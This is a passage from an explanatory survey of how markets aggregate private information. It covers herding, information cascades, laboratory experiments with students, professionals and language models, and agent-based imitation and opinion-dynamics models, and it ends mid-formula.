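In Goldbaum's *Divergent behavior in markets with idiosyncratic private information*, an unpredictable shock changes the asset's dividend each period, and every trader receives a free, noisy signal of the next shock. A trader can either rely on her signal alone or infer the shock from the price alone. Over time, traders move towards whichever approach has earned more.

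In Goldbaum's simulations the error in a signal varies as much as the shock itself, so signal users give the signal half the weight. If all traders are signal users, the price reflects half of the shock, for the same reason that it stopped at 60 in the cursed-trader example. A price reader can correct for this. She knows that a small rise in the price means better news than the rise suggests, so she buys. If price readers interpret the price correctly, Goldbaum's equations give the following results:

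| Traders relying on their own signals | Share of the shock in the price |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 97% |

A small minority of traders who use their signals is enough to supply the information, and traders who learn from the price amplify it. If nobody uses a signal, the price contains no news. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz problem, except that here the signals are free.

The correct interpretation of the price depends on how many traders are using their signals, which nobody can observe. Suppose price readers act as if half of traders are. If they are right, the price reflects 82% of the shock. If only 40% of traders use signals and estimates of risk stay the same, the price moves by about 120% of what the shock justifies. At 30%, it moves by more than five times what the shock justifies. Below about 28%, no sensible price balances buying and selling, because price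 readers take each rise as a sign of even better news and want to buy more than signal users will sell. The trend-followers at the start of this section had the same problem with *g*, since the right value depended on how much of the news the first price rise already reflected.

Whether price readers learn the right interpretation depends on how traders switch. Goldbaum began with the switching formula of Brock and Hommes and gave traders long memories. Signal users settled at about 36% of the market, and price readers learned to interpret the price almost correctly. In other simulations, traders kept leaving whichever approach was doing worse. Price readers do better whenever they read the price correctly, so the share of signal users fell, in one case to 0.4% of the market. The price became nearly efficient, but with so few signal users, small misreadings had large effects, and pricing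 errors came in clusters.

The errors were more dramatic when price readers gave more weight to recent observations. Their estimates never became precise, and the share of signal users cycled between 8% and 58%. Long periods of almost correct prices ended in sudden mispricing, which rewarded the traders who still used their own signals. Others then joined them, and the price became reliable enough for traders to start reading it again.

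## Herding when every trade moves the price

Goldbaum's price readers neglect their own signals because the price is better evidence. Traders can also decide to neglect their signals after watching what other people do. Herding means following others' actions instead of one's own signal, so a trader herds if her signal favours selling but she buys because others have been buying. In an information cascade every trader does this, but a herd can also form while some traders still act on their signals. In both cases, traders infer what others know rather than imitating them mechanically.

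Correlated trading is different from herding. If a hundred fund managers read the same bad earnings report and sell, each acts on her own information rather than copying the others. The two are hard to tell apart in trading records, which don't include the traders' private signals, so most of the evidence on herding comes from theory and laboratory experiments.

### A cascade at a fixed price

Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the first two models of cascades in 1992. In a simple example, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the event starts at even odds, and the contract costs 50 cents no matter how people trade. People decide in turn whether to buy or sell one contract. Each person has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

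The first person follows her signal. If she buys, the second person infers that her signal was good. If his own signal is good too, he buys. If it is bad, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people buy. The third person knows that the first signal was good and the second probably was, which makes the event 75% likely. A bad signal of her own would lower this only to 57%, so she buys whatever her signal is, and a cascade begins. The fourth person knows this, so he learns nothing from her purchase and faces the same choice she did.

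If the event is going to happen, the first two people both buy with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. They both sell with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Otherwise their choices cancel and the third person starts afresh. The chance that the crowd ends in the wrong cascade is therefore

0.195/(0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 25%

This figure doesn't depend on how many people follow. A person who relied only on her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of a million does only slightly better than one person. Someone who saw 100 of the signals would pick the wrong side less than once in 10,000 attempts.

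Such a cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. Even after a thousand people have bought, if someone publishes a single bad signal, no more accurate than a trader's private one, the next person with a bad signal of her own will put the event's probability at 36% and sell.

### Letting the price move

In a market, the contract would not stay at 50 cents while everyone bought it. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky worked out what difference this makes in 1998. In their model a market maker sets the price at the expected payoff given all the trades so far. With the same signals as before:

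| Trades so far | Price | Value to a trader with a good signal | Value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 cents | 70 cents | 30 cents |
| One buy | 70 cents | 84 cents | 50 cents |
| Two buys | 84 cents | 93 cents | 70 cents |

After two buys, a trader with a bad signal still thinks the event is 70% likely, but the contract costs 84 cents, so she sells. A bad signal multiplies the odds by 3/7 and a good one by 7/3, so after any number of trades the price lies between the valuations of a trader with a bad signal and one with a good signal. Every trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, and the price equals the fundamental value at each step.

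For this to work, the price must move by the right amount after each trade. The market maker therefore has to know how reliable the signals are and be able to count on traders to act rationally on them. There must also be only one uncertainty, whether the event will happen.

Trading must also be cheap. *Learning, Cascades and Transaction Costs* (Romano, 2004) showed that fixed and proportional trading costs both lead to cascades even when the price adjusts. Suppose each trade in the example costs 5 cents. Once the price reaches 97 cents, a good signal raises a trader's valuation by about 2 cents and a bad one lowers it by 4, so nobody trades and the price stops reflecting new signals. But by then the price is wrong only about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for the cascade at a fixed price.

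### Is there any news?

Herding returns if the market maker doesn't know whether other traders are informed. Hansen and Lee (2025) describe an experiment based on Avery and Zemsky's model of this case in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. There is a 15% chance of news about an asset. Without news, the asset is worth 50. With news, it is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and 95% of traders have a signal that is right 70% of the time. All other traders buy, sell or abstain at random.

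Anyone with a signal knows that there is news, so she takes earlier trades seriously. The market maker thinks that most trades are probably noise and adjusts the price cautiously. Bayes' rule gives these figures:

| Trades so far | Price | Value to an informed trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| One buy | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| Two buys | 60.3 | 68.6 |
| Three buys | 68.9 | 68.6 |

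After two buys, even a trader with a bad signal thinks the asset is underpriced, so she buys too. Her purchase is evidence that there is some news, because random traders buy only a third of the time, but it doesn't show whether the news is good or bad. The evidence of news raises the price to 68.9, and the next trader with a bad signal sells. In this example the herd lasts for one trade.

Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, note that prices hardly move during herding in Avery and Zemsky's main example. To get a bubble, Avery and Zemsky had to add uncertainty about the quality of traders' information, and even then large price movements were extremely unlikely. Many economists concluded that rational herding needs very special conditions and does little harm.

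### Signals that favour extreme outcomes

Park and Sabourian disagreed, finding that herding needs only three possible values and the right kind of signal. In their example, a bank fails and investors wonder about a competitor. The competitor may fail too, perhaps because it made the same mistakes, or it may be unaffected, or it may thrive by taking over the failed bank's customers.

Suppose the competitor is equally likely to fail, be unaffected or thrive, which would make its shares worth 0, 50 or 100. One investor receives a signal that suggests an extreme outcome, because its chances of occurring in those three cases are 60%, 20% and 40%. Park and Sabourian call such a signal U-shaped. Another investor's signal is hill-shaped and favours the middle outcome, with chances of 40%, 60% and 20%. The table shows how the two investors respond when good or bad news rules out one of the extremes.

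| | Price | Value with the U-shaped signal | Value with the hill-shaped signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news yet | 50 | 41.7 (sell) | 41.7 (sell) |
| Good news rules out failure | 75 | 83.3 (buy) | 62.5 (sell) |
| Bad news rules out thriving | 25 | 12.5 (sell) | 30 (buy) |

Both investors begin as sellers. Once failure is ruled out, the first investor's signal favours thriving over being unaffected, so she switches to buying after a price rise. She is herding by Park and Sabourian's definition, which is a switch from selling to buying as prices rise or from buying to selling as they fall. The second investor is a contrarian, who switches against the direction of the price. The full model has no announcements, but a long run of purchases can make the worst outcome almost as unlikely as good news would.

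Park and Sabourian proved that only traders with U-shaped signals herd and only those with hill-shaped signals act as contrarians. Both behaviours will sometimes occur if there are enough noise traders. With too few, the market maker protects itself by setting such a wide bid-ask spread that a trader may have no reason to switch between buying and selling. Herding is self-reinforcing because herders keep buying as the price rises, whereas contrarian trading pushes the price back and so removes its own cause. Both make the price respond more strongly to each trade than it would if traders never switched.

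Switching of this kind harms aggregation much less than a cascade does. The herding investor still uses her signal, which is why she values the shares at 83.3 when the market values them at 75. Other traders also keep acting on their signals, and the price converges to the true value in the long run, though it can swing widely before then.

### Students and professionals

People do herd when the price is fixed. Park and Sgroi (2016) report that herding reached 73% of the predicted level in the first published experiment, which Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran in 1997.

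Two experiments in 2005 let trades move the price. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino used students, while Mathias Drehmann, Jörg Oechssler and Andreas Roider ran theirs over the internet. Both tested the simple case in which the asset has two possible values and nobody should herd, and both found little herding. But many participants made the opposite mistake and traded against the crowd when their signal agreed with it. Park and Sgroi (2008) write in *When Herding and Contrarianism Foster Market Efficiency* that final prices in the internet experiment stayed too close to the starting price and tended to drift back towards it.

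In 2009 Cipriani and Guarino published another experiment, with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. The participants traded in groups of eight, and a computer set the price by Bayes' rule. Before each trade, they stated what they would do with a good signal and what they would do with a bad one. The computer then picked one of them to trade. The two answers together show whether a participant is ignoring her signal, which her trade alone would not reveal.

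When everyone knew that there was news, so that following one's signal was always best, the professionals planned to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one in only 46% of decisions. In about another 19%, they followed one signal and would have abstained on the other. They made outright mistakes, such as selling on good news and buying on bad, in 3.4%. In most of the rest, almost a third of all decisions, they planned the same trade on either signal or refused to trade at all. Contrarian plans were more common than herding.

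The uncertainty about news described above sometimes made herding the best choice. Park and Sgroi report that the professionals herded in 23% of the cases where, according to the theory, they should have.

Park and Sgroi's experiment, with students, was the first to test U-shaped and hill-shaped signals. It covered six versions of a market and about 1,350 trades. About 75% of decisions matched the theory, much as in the 2005 experiments, but the rate was 79% for people whose signal was simply good or bad news, 65% for those with hill-shaped signals and 45% for those with U-shaped ones. Herding occurred in about 30% of the cases where the theory predicted it, and contrarian trading in about 77%.

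Receiving a U-shaped signal made herding only 8% more likely than receiving any other signal, whereas a hill-shaped signal made contrarian trading 50% more likely. The difference makes sense if people already lean towards trading against the crowd, because that tendency makes them more likely to follow a signal that calls for contrarian trading and less likely to follow one that calls for herding.

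Some participants declined to trade, which also kept their signals out of the price. In Park and Sgroi's theory, an informed trader always gains by either buying or selling, so they used never abstaining as a simple test of rationality. A U-shaped signal had a significantly stronger effect on herding among participants who passed this test than among the rest. The test is a little harsh, since participants began with a share and could reasonably see keeping it as a mildly optimistic bet on its value.

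In the 2008 analysis, observed prices averaged 7% below those that fully rational traders would have produced. Most sequences of signals should have raised prices, but contrarian selling limited the rise. To explain the prices with rational traders alone, Park and Sgroi would have had to assume about 3.6 times as much noise trading as there actually was. Risk aversion and loss aversion explained the behaviour poorly.

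All these experiments fixed the order in which participants traded. In *Herding, Contrarianism and Delay in Financial Market Trading* (2009), Park and Sgroi let participants choose when to trade, and both herding and contrarian trading became significantly more pronounced. Traders with extreme information tended to trade first.

### The same experiment with language models

Hansen and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve system, repeated the professionals' experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. All four are now well behind the best models. The share of decisions that followed both signals was as follows:

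| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows there is news | 46% | 61% |
| News is uncertain | 51% | 97% |

Hansen and Lee call following one's signal "rational" and suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But when news was uncertain, herding would have been more profitable in over a third of the models' decisions, and the models never herded. Their written reasoning shows why. In nearly two-thirds of the passages, a model valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. It ignored what earlier trades implied, as a fully cursed trader would.

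This also explains the difference between the two rows. When news was uncertain, the price stayed close to 50, so a trader who thought the asset was worth either 70 or 30 would buy on good signals and sell on bad ones. When everyone knew there was news, the price moved further, and all the cascade trading was contrarian. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales, and two copies of a model produced plans to buy even on a bad signal, because even the lower value, 30, seemed to be above the asking price.

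If every trader reasoned this way, the price could not reflect many signals. After two buys it would be 84. The next trader would value the asset at no more than 70 and sell regardless of her signal, and a market maker who expected rational traders would mistake the sale for bad news and lower the price to 70. However many traders arrived, the price would never rise above 84 or fall below 16. Prices in the 2005 internet experiment also stayed near their starting point, so some human participants may have made the same reasoning error. Overconfidence in one's own signal would have a similar effect, and Park and Sgroi cite separate evidence that experimental traders overrate their information.

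Given instructions that said explicitly when herding was the best choice, the models in Hansen and Lee's study herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was best in 82%. Their average expected earnings in the markets with uncertain news still rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experimental currency. Labeling the good signal red and the bad one green made Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade the wrong way every time but did not affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

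### Prices that locked in

In Cipriani and Guarino's experiments and in Park and Sgroi's, a computer acted as the rational market maker. It was given the reliability of the signals and calculated what each trade implied, so it did much of the aggregation. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, replaced the market maker with a double auction in which people traded with one another.

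Eight students at the National University of Singapore traded an asset that paid either one dollar or nothing, depending on a coin toss. Trading lasted nine periods of 90 seconds. Before each period from the second on, one trader received a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. With *k* more good signals than bad ones so far, the fundamental value is

1/(1 + 2^(−*k*)) dollars

so it rises from 50 cents to 67 after one good signal and to 80 after two. In other versions, four traders or all eight saw each signal, or all the signals arrived together before the second period. The table shows the correlation between prices and the fundamental value from the second period on.

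| Who saw each signal | One signal per period | All signals at once |
|---|---|---|
| One trader | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Four traders | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| All eight traders | 0.59 | 0.77 |

When signals arrived one at a time and only one trader saw each, the price contained no information about the asset's value and wasn't volatile. In many sessions, trades soon settled at a single price and stayed there. Shachat and Srinivasan's estimates of this price ranged from 40 to 89 cents across the eight sessions. Each group traded in three markets in a row, and the price often carried over to the next market, although everyone knew that a new coin toss had decided the new asset's payoff.

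In a working paper, Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) found that prices in their experimental markets were on average further from the fundamental value than a constant price of 50 cents would have been. Showing each signal to two traders instead of one made no difference. In one session, the price finally fell from its habitual level when a trader who had bought as much of the asset as she could afford saw a bad signal in the last period and sold quickly at lower prices.

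Many traders did use their signals, so the pattern Shachat and Srinivasan call an "informational price cascade" was not an information cascade in the usual sense. Everyone started with five units. Those who saw a good signal ended with 5.9 on average, and those who saw a bad one ended with 4.1. Individual holdings varied so much that the difference in averages was not statistically significant, but the two distributions clearly differed.

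The signals failed to reach the price because other people traded so much. About three-quarters of the first trades in each period were between two people who had not seen the latest signal. Fewer than half of the informed traders' own trades would have revealed the signal, even to someone who knew who was trading. Since all trades were anonymous, an informed trader could buy at the usual price without anyone noticing.

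This failure is more serious than those in the herding models, where the price at least moves in the right direction after each informative trade. In the successful markets of Corgnet and colleagues, the traders' combined clues were enough to determine the answer, and all of them arrived before trading began. Here some doubt remained even after eight signals, which made a wrong price harder to recognise. Giving each signal to more traders and releasing all the signals early both helped, which suggests that prices are most likely to lock in when information arrives slowly and few people have it.

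### An estimate from a real stock

Researchers can estimate herding from trading records without seeing traders' private signals, if they assume a particular model is correct. Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a structural model of herd behavior in financial markets*, used a version of Avery and Zemsky's model in which traders are uncertain whether there is news, and applied it to the 1995 trading records of one New York Stock Exchange stock. According to Park and Sgroi's summary, herding accounted for about 4% of the stock's price movements.

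That figure covers only herding that arises from uncertainty about news. It leaves out herding on U-shaped signals, irrational herding, and contrarian trading, which was the more common mistake in the laboratory. One stock in one year is also too little data to estimate how much herding occurs in a crisis, when Park and Sabourian expect it most. They suggest that after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, many investors thought other financial institutions would either fail or thrive. In their model, this kind of belief leads to herding.

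## Imitation among traders in agent-based markets

The herding traders in the previous section copied others because they had inferred something from what others did. In many agent-based models, traders imitate others without inferring anything. These models simulate many traders who follow stated rules, and the price results from their trades. One common rule is to move towards the opinions of the traders one meets. A trader who follows this rule may pick up good or bad information and does not try to tell which it is.

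### Averaging opinions

Suppose at first that there is no price, and that the 100 traders in the running example each start with their own signal as their opinion and then talk to one another. Under a rule the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and those of the people she listens to. If every opinion can eventually reach everyone, the group normally converges on a single weighted average of the original signals. A person's signal gets more weight if many people listen to her, and more still if those listeners have many listeners of their own.

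If everyone receives as much attention as she gives, all the weights are equal. The group settles on the average signal of 70, which has a standard error of 1. Now suppose that 99 of the traders average their own opinion only with that of one popular trader, who averages all 100 opinions equally. Her signal ends up with 34% of the weight. If it is 85, the group settles on 75. The typical error depends on the weights:

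standard deviation of the group's error = 10 × √(sum of the squared weights)

This is 3.4 for the group with the popular trader. Adding more traders would hardly reduce it, because she keeps a third of the weight however many there are.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved the general result that, as a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. A small set of people who get some attention from everyone, even indirectly, is enough to prevent this. Whether the consensus is correct does not depend on how quickly people reach it.

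The result assumes that the original errors average out. If the traders had already combined their signals with the starting belief of 50, as cursed traders do, their opinions would average 60, and balanced conversation would not change that average.

### Two experiments with opposite conclusions

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing between rounds. They were paid for accurate answers but not for agreeing with each other.

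Seeing other answers brought the students' estimates much closer together but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students grew more confident. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine a crowd's accuracy.

Their results leave room for a more favourable reading, because three quantities are tied together by arithmetic:

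group's squared error = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

If the variance of guesses falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Suppose two people guess 60 and 80 and the truth is 72. If each moves halfway towards their average of 70, the group is still off by 2, but the individual errors fall from 12 and 8 to 7 and 3. A price that depends only on the average opinion would not change, but an observer who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy would wrongly conclude that the average had improved.

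*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment that Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online, put most of them in networks of 40, and asked for three estimates of quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Between estimates, participants saw the average answer of their network neighbours. In the decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours. In the centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more neighbours than the rest.

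In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%. The error fell because people whose first estimates were accurate revised them less, so their opinions counted for more. If everyone's estimates had counted equally, the error would not have changed. In a control group without social information, the error of the average did not change significantly.

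The centralised networks did not improve reliably. The error of the average fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. This is close to what Golub and Jackson's theory predicts. Becker attributes the earlier negative finding to groups that were too small and too few to reveal an improvement.

The kind of question matters too. The Zurich students' first guesses about murders had an arithmetic mean of 838, when the true figure was 198, because a few guesses were enormous. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which was 174. They noted that the group's error fell slightly under social influence, because seeing the inflated average led people to raise their low guesses.

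Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the best distribution of influence in a group depends on its members' initial guesses. When a few wild guesses distort the average, a group does better if one random member has extra influence, because that member is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. Without such guesses, equal influence works better. Beliefs about a yes/no contract can't go above 100%, which limits how far wild guesses can distort the average, so equal influence is probably safer in a prediction market.

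### Traders who convert one another

Averaging opinions eventually produces a stable consensus, but in a model that the economist Alan Kirman published in 1993, the crowd never settles. The model explains why ants with two identical food sources crowd around one for a while and then switch to the other, as entomologists had observed. It applies equally to traders who are either optimists or pessimists.

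At each step, the model picks one trader at random. With probability ε she changes her mind unprompted. With probability *q* she instead meets another random trader and adopts that trader's opinion. If there are *N* traders,

chance of one more optimist = share of pessimists × [ε + *q* × optimists/(*N* − 1)]

and the chance of one more pessimist has the same form. The population spends most of its time near unanimity if

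ε < *q*/(*N* − 1)

A trader must be less likely to change her mind unprompted than to adopt the opinion of any one particular trader in the other camp. If the two chances are equal, every split is equally likely. If an unprompted change is more likely, the population stays around an even split.

With 100 traders and *q* = 50%, the threshold for ε is about 0.5%. When ε = 5%, the larger camp averages about 60 traders. When ε = 0.1%, at least 90 traders are in the same camp about two-thirds of the time. *Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) solves the model exactly and shows that the time the crowd takes to switch sides depends only on ε. This time is about 1/(2ε) rounds, or 500 when ε = 0.1%, where a round gives each trader one turn on average. Stronger imitation makes the crowd more lopsided but doesn't make it switch less often.

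Kirman's model has no price, but we can add one by supposing that optimists value the asset at 80, pessimists at 60, and the price is the average valuation. With ε = 5%, the price is typically about 2 away from 70. With ε = 0.1%, it is at least 8 away about two-thirds of the time, and it occasionally moves from one extreme to the other without any news. Its long-run average is still 70, so a price can be unbiased even if it is nearly always wrong.

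The threshold falls as the market grows. With a million traders and the same *q*, ε would have to be below one in two million, so traders would hardly ever think for themselves. Near-unanimity is more plausible in a large market if each trader responds to the mood of the whole crowd rather than to one acquaintance.

### Optimists, pessimists and the price

Thomas Lux made that change in *Herd Behaviour, Bubbles and Crashes* (1995). Let *x* be the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists. Pessimists become optimists at a rate proportional to e^(*ax*), and optimists become pessimists at a rate proportional to e^(−*ax*), where *a* is the strength of imitation. The two flows balance when

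(1 − *x*)e^(*ax*) = (1 + *x*)e^(−*ax*)

If *a* is at most 1, an even split is the only solution. Above 1, an even split is unstable and the crowd moves to one side. At *a* = 1.5, about 93% of traders end up with the same opinion, whatever the number of traders.

Optimists buy and pessimists sell. Fundamental traders, who know what the asset is worth, trade against them, and the price settles where

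price = fundamental value + *x* × (speculators' trading volume / fundamental traders' response to a gap of 1)

If the ratio in brackets is 10 and the fundamental value is 70, the price with 93% optimists is 78.6. Lux's traders also become more optimistic when the price rises. If they respond strongly enough, the price cycles. Optimism raises the price, which converts more pessimists until few are left. The price then stops rising, which removes one of the reasons for optimism, and the process reverses.

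Lux and Michele Marchesi extended the model in 1999. Their traders also switch between speculating and trading on the fundamental value, depending on which is more profitable, and the fundamental value itself changes with random news. The news follows a bell curve, but extreme price changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve, and calm periods alternate with turbulent ones, as in real markets. The price still stays close to the fundamental value on average. Imitation can therefore produce realistic turbulence with or without lasting mispricing.

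As in Brock and Hommes's model, some traders in both of these markets know the fundamental value from the start, so nobody has to pool private signals.

### Clusters that trade as one

*Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* (Cont and Bouchaud, 2000) models traders who act in groups, like investors in the same fund. Links form between traders at random, and traders connected by a chain of links form a cluster. Each period, each cluster buys, sells or does nothing, and the price changes in proportion to total purchases minus total sales. The average number of links per trader, *c*, determines how large the clusters are.

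If traders acted independently, their many small orders would add up to price changes that follow a bell curve. A large cluster moves the price like one giant trader, so extreme changes become more common. Excess kurtosis, which measures how common extreme changes are, is 0 for a bell curve and between 2 and 50 for daily returns on real assets. With 1,000 orders per period, Cont and Bouchaud's formula gives about 10 when *c* is 0.9 and less than 0.05 when *c* is 0.5.

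We can work out the effect on information by adding an assumption that Cont and Bouchaud do not make. Suppose each cluster shares a single signal, with an error of 10 as before, and the price equals the average opinion. The earlier formula for squared weights then applies to clusters instead of individuals. If 10,000 traders are independent, the price has a typical error of 0.1. At *c* = 0.9, the price is only as accurate as it would be with about 1,000 independent traders, and the error is 0.32. Adding traders would still reduce this error. Once *c* exceeds 1, however, one cluster contains a fixed share of the market. At *c* = 1.5 that share is 58%, and the error stays near 5.8 however many people trade.

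In the original model, the clusters decide at random and there is no fundamental value. If there were one, nothing would draw the price back to it, and the typical gap between them would keep growing. Cont and Bouchaud meant the model only for short periods, such as minutes within a trading day. *Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets*, a survey, notes that the model also lacks the correlations over time found in real price data.

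### Many models, one set of facts

Frequent extreme returns are evidently easy to produce. Cont and Bouchaud produce them with clusters, and Lux and Marchesi with conversion and switching. Cont and Bouchaud point out that traders who never imitate anyone could also produce them if their order sizes varied enormously, although the simplest version of that explanation implies an infinite variance that the data do not show. *Betting and Belief* (2016), a paper on climate prediction markets, cites a simulation by Tseng and colleagues in which zero-intelligence traders reproduced some features of prices in a real election market.

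A model with many adjustable parameters is especially hard to test, since it can fit the same facts in several ways. Cont and Bouchaud criticised a rival model on this ground, because nobody could tell which ingredient produced the result. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, a review, calls the Lux–Marchesi model "terribly complicated" compared with Cont and Bouchaud's. But their simpler model still has the problem, and they acknowledge that keeping *c* just below 1 may seem arbitrary, though they add that a range of values will do.

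One reply is to estimate the parameters instead of choosing them, which leaves much less room for tuning. In *Estimation of Agent-Based Models* (2005), Simone Alfarano, Thomas Lux and Friedrich Wagner simplified Kirman's mechanism enough to derive a formula for the distribution of returns. This let them infer from market data how readily traders convert one another and how often they switch unprompted.

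The reply answers only part of the objection, because the estimates assume that imitation causes the extreme returns and show how strong it would then have to be. They also provide little information about mispricing. A price that is always 10 too high changes by the same amounts as a correct one, so a model could match every price change and still be wrong about the distance from the fundamental value.

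### Imitation in prediction markets

Whether imitation harms a prediction market depends partly on how traders bet. In the example from earlier sections, three equally wealthy groups put an event's probability at 90%, 50% and 50%. Only the first group has evidence, so the fundamental value is 90 cents. If traders have logarithmic utility, the price is their average belief, 63.3 cents. If the groups talk before trading and each moves halfway towards the average, the price doesn't change.

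Risk-neutral traders would set the price at 50 cents if they didn't talk. After they move halfway towards the average belief, their beliefs are 76.7%, 56.7% and 56.7%, and Manski's condition gives a price of 56.7 cents. If they talk until they agree, the price reaches 63.3 cents. Imitation improves the price here because it leads the other groups to bet partly on the first group's evidence. But if everyone simply copied one of the uninformed groups, the price would be 50 cents and the evidence would be lost.

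Simulated traders can also choose whom to copy. In *Betting and Belief*, traders bet on future temperatures and revise their beliefs according to how much the people in their social network have earned. Carbon dioxide drives the simulated climate in some runs and the sun drives it in others, and most traders soon come to believe in the true cause. Profits are a better guide than popularity, but only because temperature contracts keep paying out. Traders betting on a single election have no record of payouts to learn from until the market has closed.

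*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies deliberate distortion by simulating an election market. Its traders have limited budgets, receive noisy private signals each period, and revise their valuations after the price moves. A manipulator in such a market needs money to move the price, whereas in Golub and Jackson's networks an agent needs only other people's attention to influence their beliefs.

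## Adaptive expectations and selective listening in one market

The models so far mostly give traders one bad habit at a time. Real traders are likely to have several, and one may partly cancel another. Aldashev, Carletti and Righi (2010), in *Adaptive Expectations, Confirmatory Bias, and Informational Efficiency*, simulated a market whose traders rely on past prices and also talk to one another, but ignore those whose views are too far from their own. In some settings, strengthening one habit brought the price closer to the fundamental value because the other habit was also present. The paper appeared in a journal as *Follies subdued* (2011).

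Ignoring people who disagree is a form of confirmatory bias, the tendency to discard information that differs too much from what one already believes.

In the model, all prices and forecasts lie between 0 and 1. Traders start with forecasts spread evenly over that range, and the average forecast, 0.5, is the fundamental value. In the simulations, the asset first sells for 0.9, like a new company's shares when bankers price them far too high. Trading may then bring the price down to 0.5 or leave it above that value.

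### Listening only to people who nearly agree

Each period a share γ of the traders revise their forecasts. A trader who revises meets a random partner and learns the partner's forecast. If the two forecasts differ by less than a threshold σ, she takes their average, and otherwise she keeps her own. She then combines this view with the last price, which gets a weight of α:

new forecast = α × last price + (1 − α) × her view after the meeting

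Suppose α is 0.3, the price is 0.9, her forecast is 0.4 and her partner's is 0.5. If σ is above 0.1, she listens, and her new forecast is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.585. If σ is 0.1 or less, she ignores her partner and forecasts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. In that case she follows the standard adaptive rule with *w* = α.

A higher σ makes traders more open and therefore less biased. Confusingly, Aldashev and colleagues often call σ itself the degree of confirmatory bias in the working paper. In the doctoral thesis *Essays in Information Aggregation and Political Economics* (2012), which includes a version of the journal article, Righi measures the bias as 1 − σ instead.

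The listening rule comes from a model of public opinion that Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published in 2000. *Persuasion dynamics* justifies the threshold on the grounds that people who disagree too much don't bother to discuss the matter. A crowd that follows the rule ends up in one or more camps, each with a single opinion. *Bounded confidence and Social networks* puts the number of large camps at 1/(2σ), rounded down, so there is one when σ is 0.3, two when it is 0.2 and five when it is 0.1. The formula summarises computer simulations; according to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), nobody can solve the model exactly.

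### How the price moves

A trader buys one unit if her forecast is above the last price and sells one if it is below, as long as the expected gain exceeds a trading cost of 0.005. At some price, the numbers of buyers and sellers would be equal. The actual price moves only part of the way there:

new price = β × balancing price + (1 − β) × last price

Here β is the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers at the last price, as a share of all traders. Suppose the last price is 0.9 and nobody has changed her forecast yet. About 10% of traders then want to buy and 90% want to sell, so β is 0.8. The balancing price is 0.5, so the new price is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

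Each trader trades one unit no matter how strongly she disagrees with the price, so the price that balances buying and selling is the median forecast. The median equals the average when forecasts are evenly spread, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 70% of traders forecast 0.4 and 30% forecast 0.9. The average is 0.55, but the price settles near 0.4 because most traders would sell at anything much higher. If σ is above 0.5, the two groups listen to each other and their forecasts converge to 0.55. As with Manski's risk-neutral traders, conversation can add information that the trades leave out, but the simulations can't show this because their forecasts are evenly spread.

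### Each habit on its own

If traders rely entirely on the last price (α = 1) and all revise every period, they all forecast 0.9 immediately. Nobody then expects to gain by trading, so the price stays at 0.9 forever.

Aldashev and colleagues show that the price hardly moves even if some traders are slower to revise. Those who have revised all forecast 0.9 and buy when the price falls below that by more than the trading cost, so the price stays within about 0.005 of 0.9. This holds only if enough traders revise at the start. By the paper's equations, γ must be above about 0.44 when the price starts at 0.9. If γ is 0.2, the first new price is about 0.72, later revisers adopt that as their forecast, and the price stays near it.

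Now suppose that traders ignore the price (α = 0) and also ignore one another. Their forecasts never change, and the price obeys

next gap = gap − 2 × gap²

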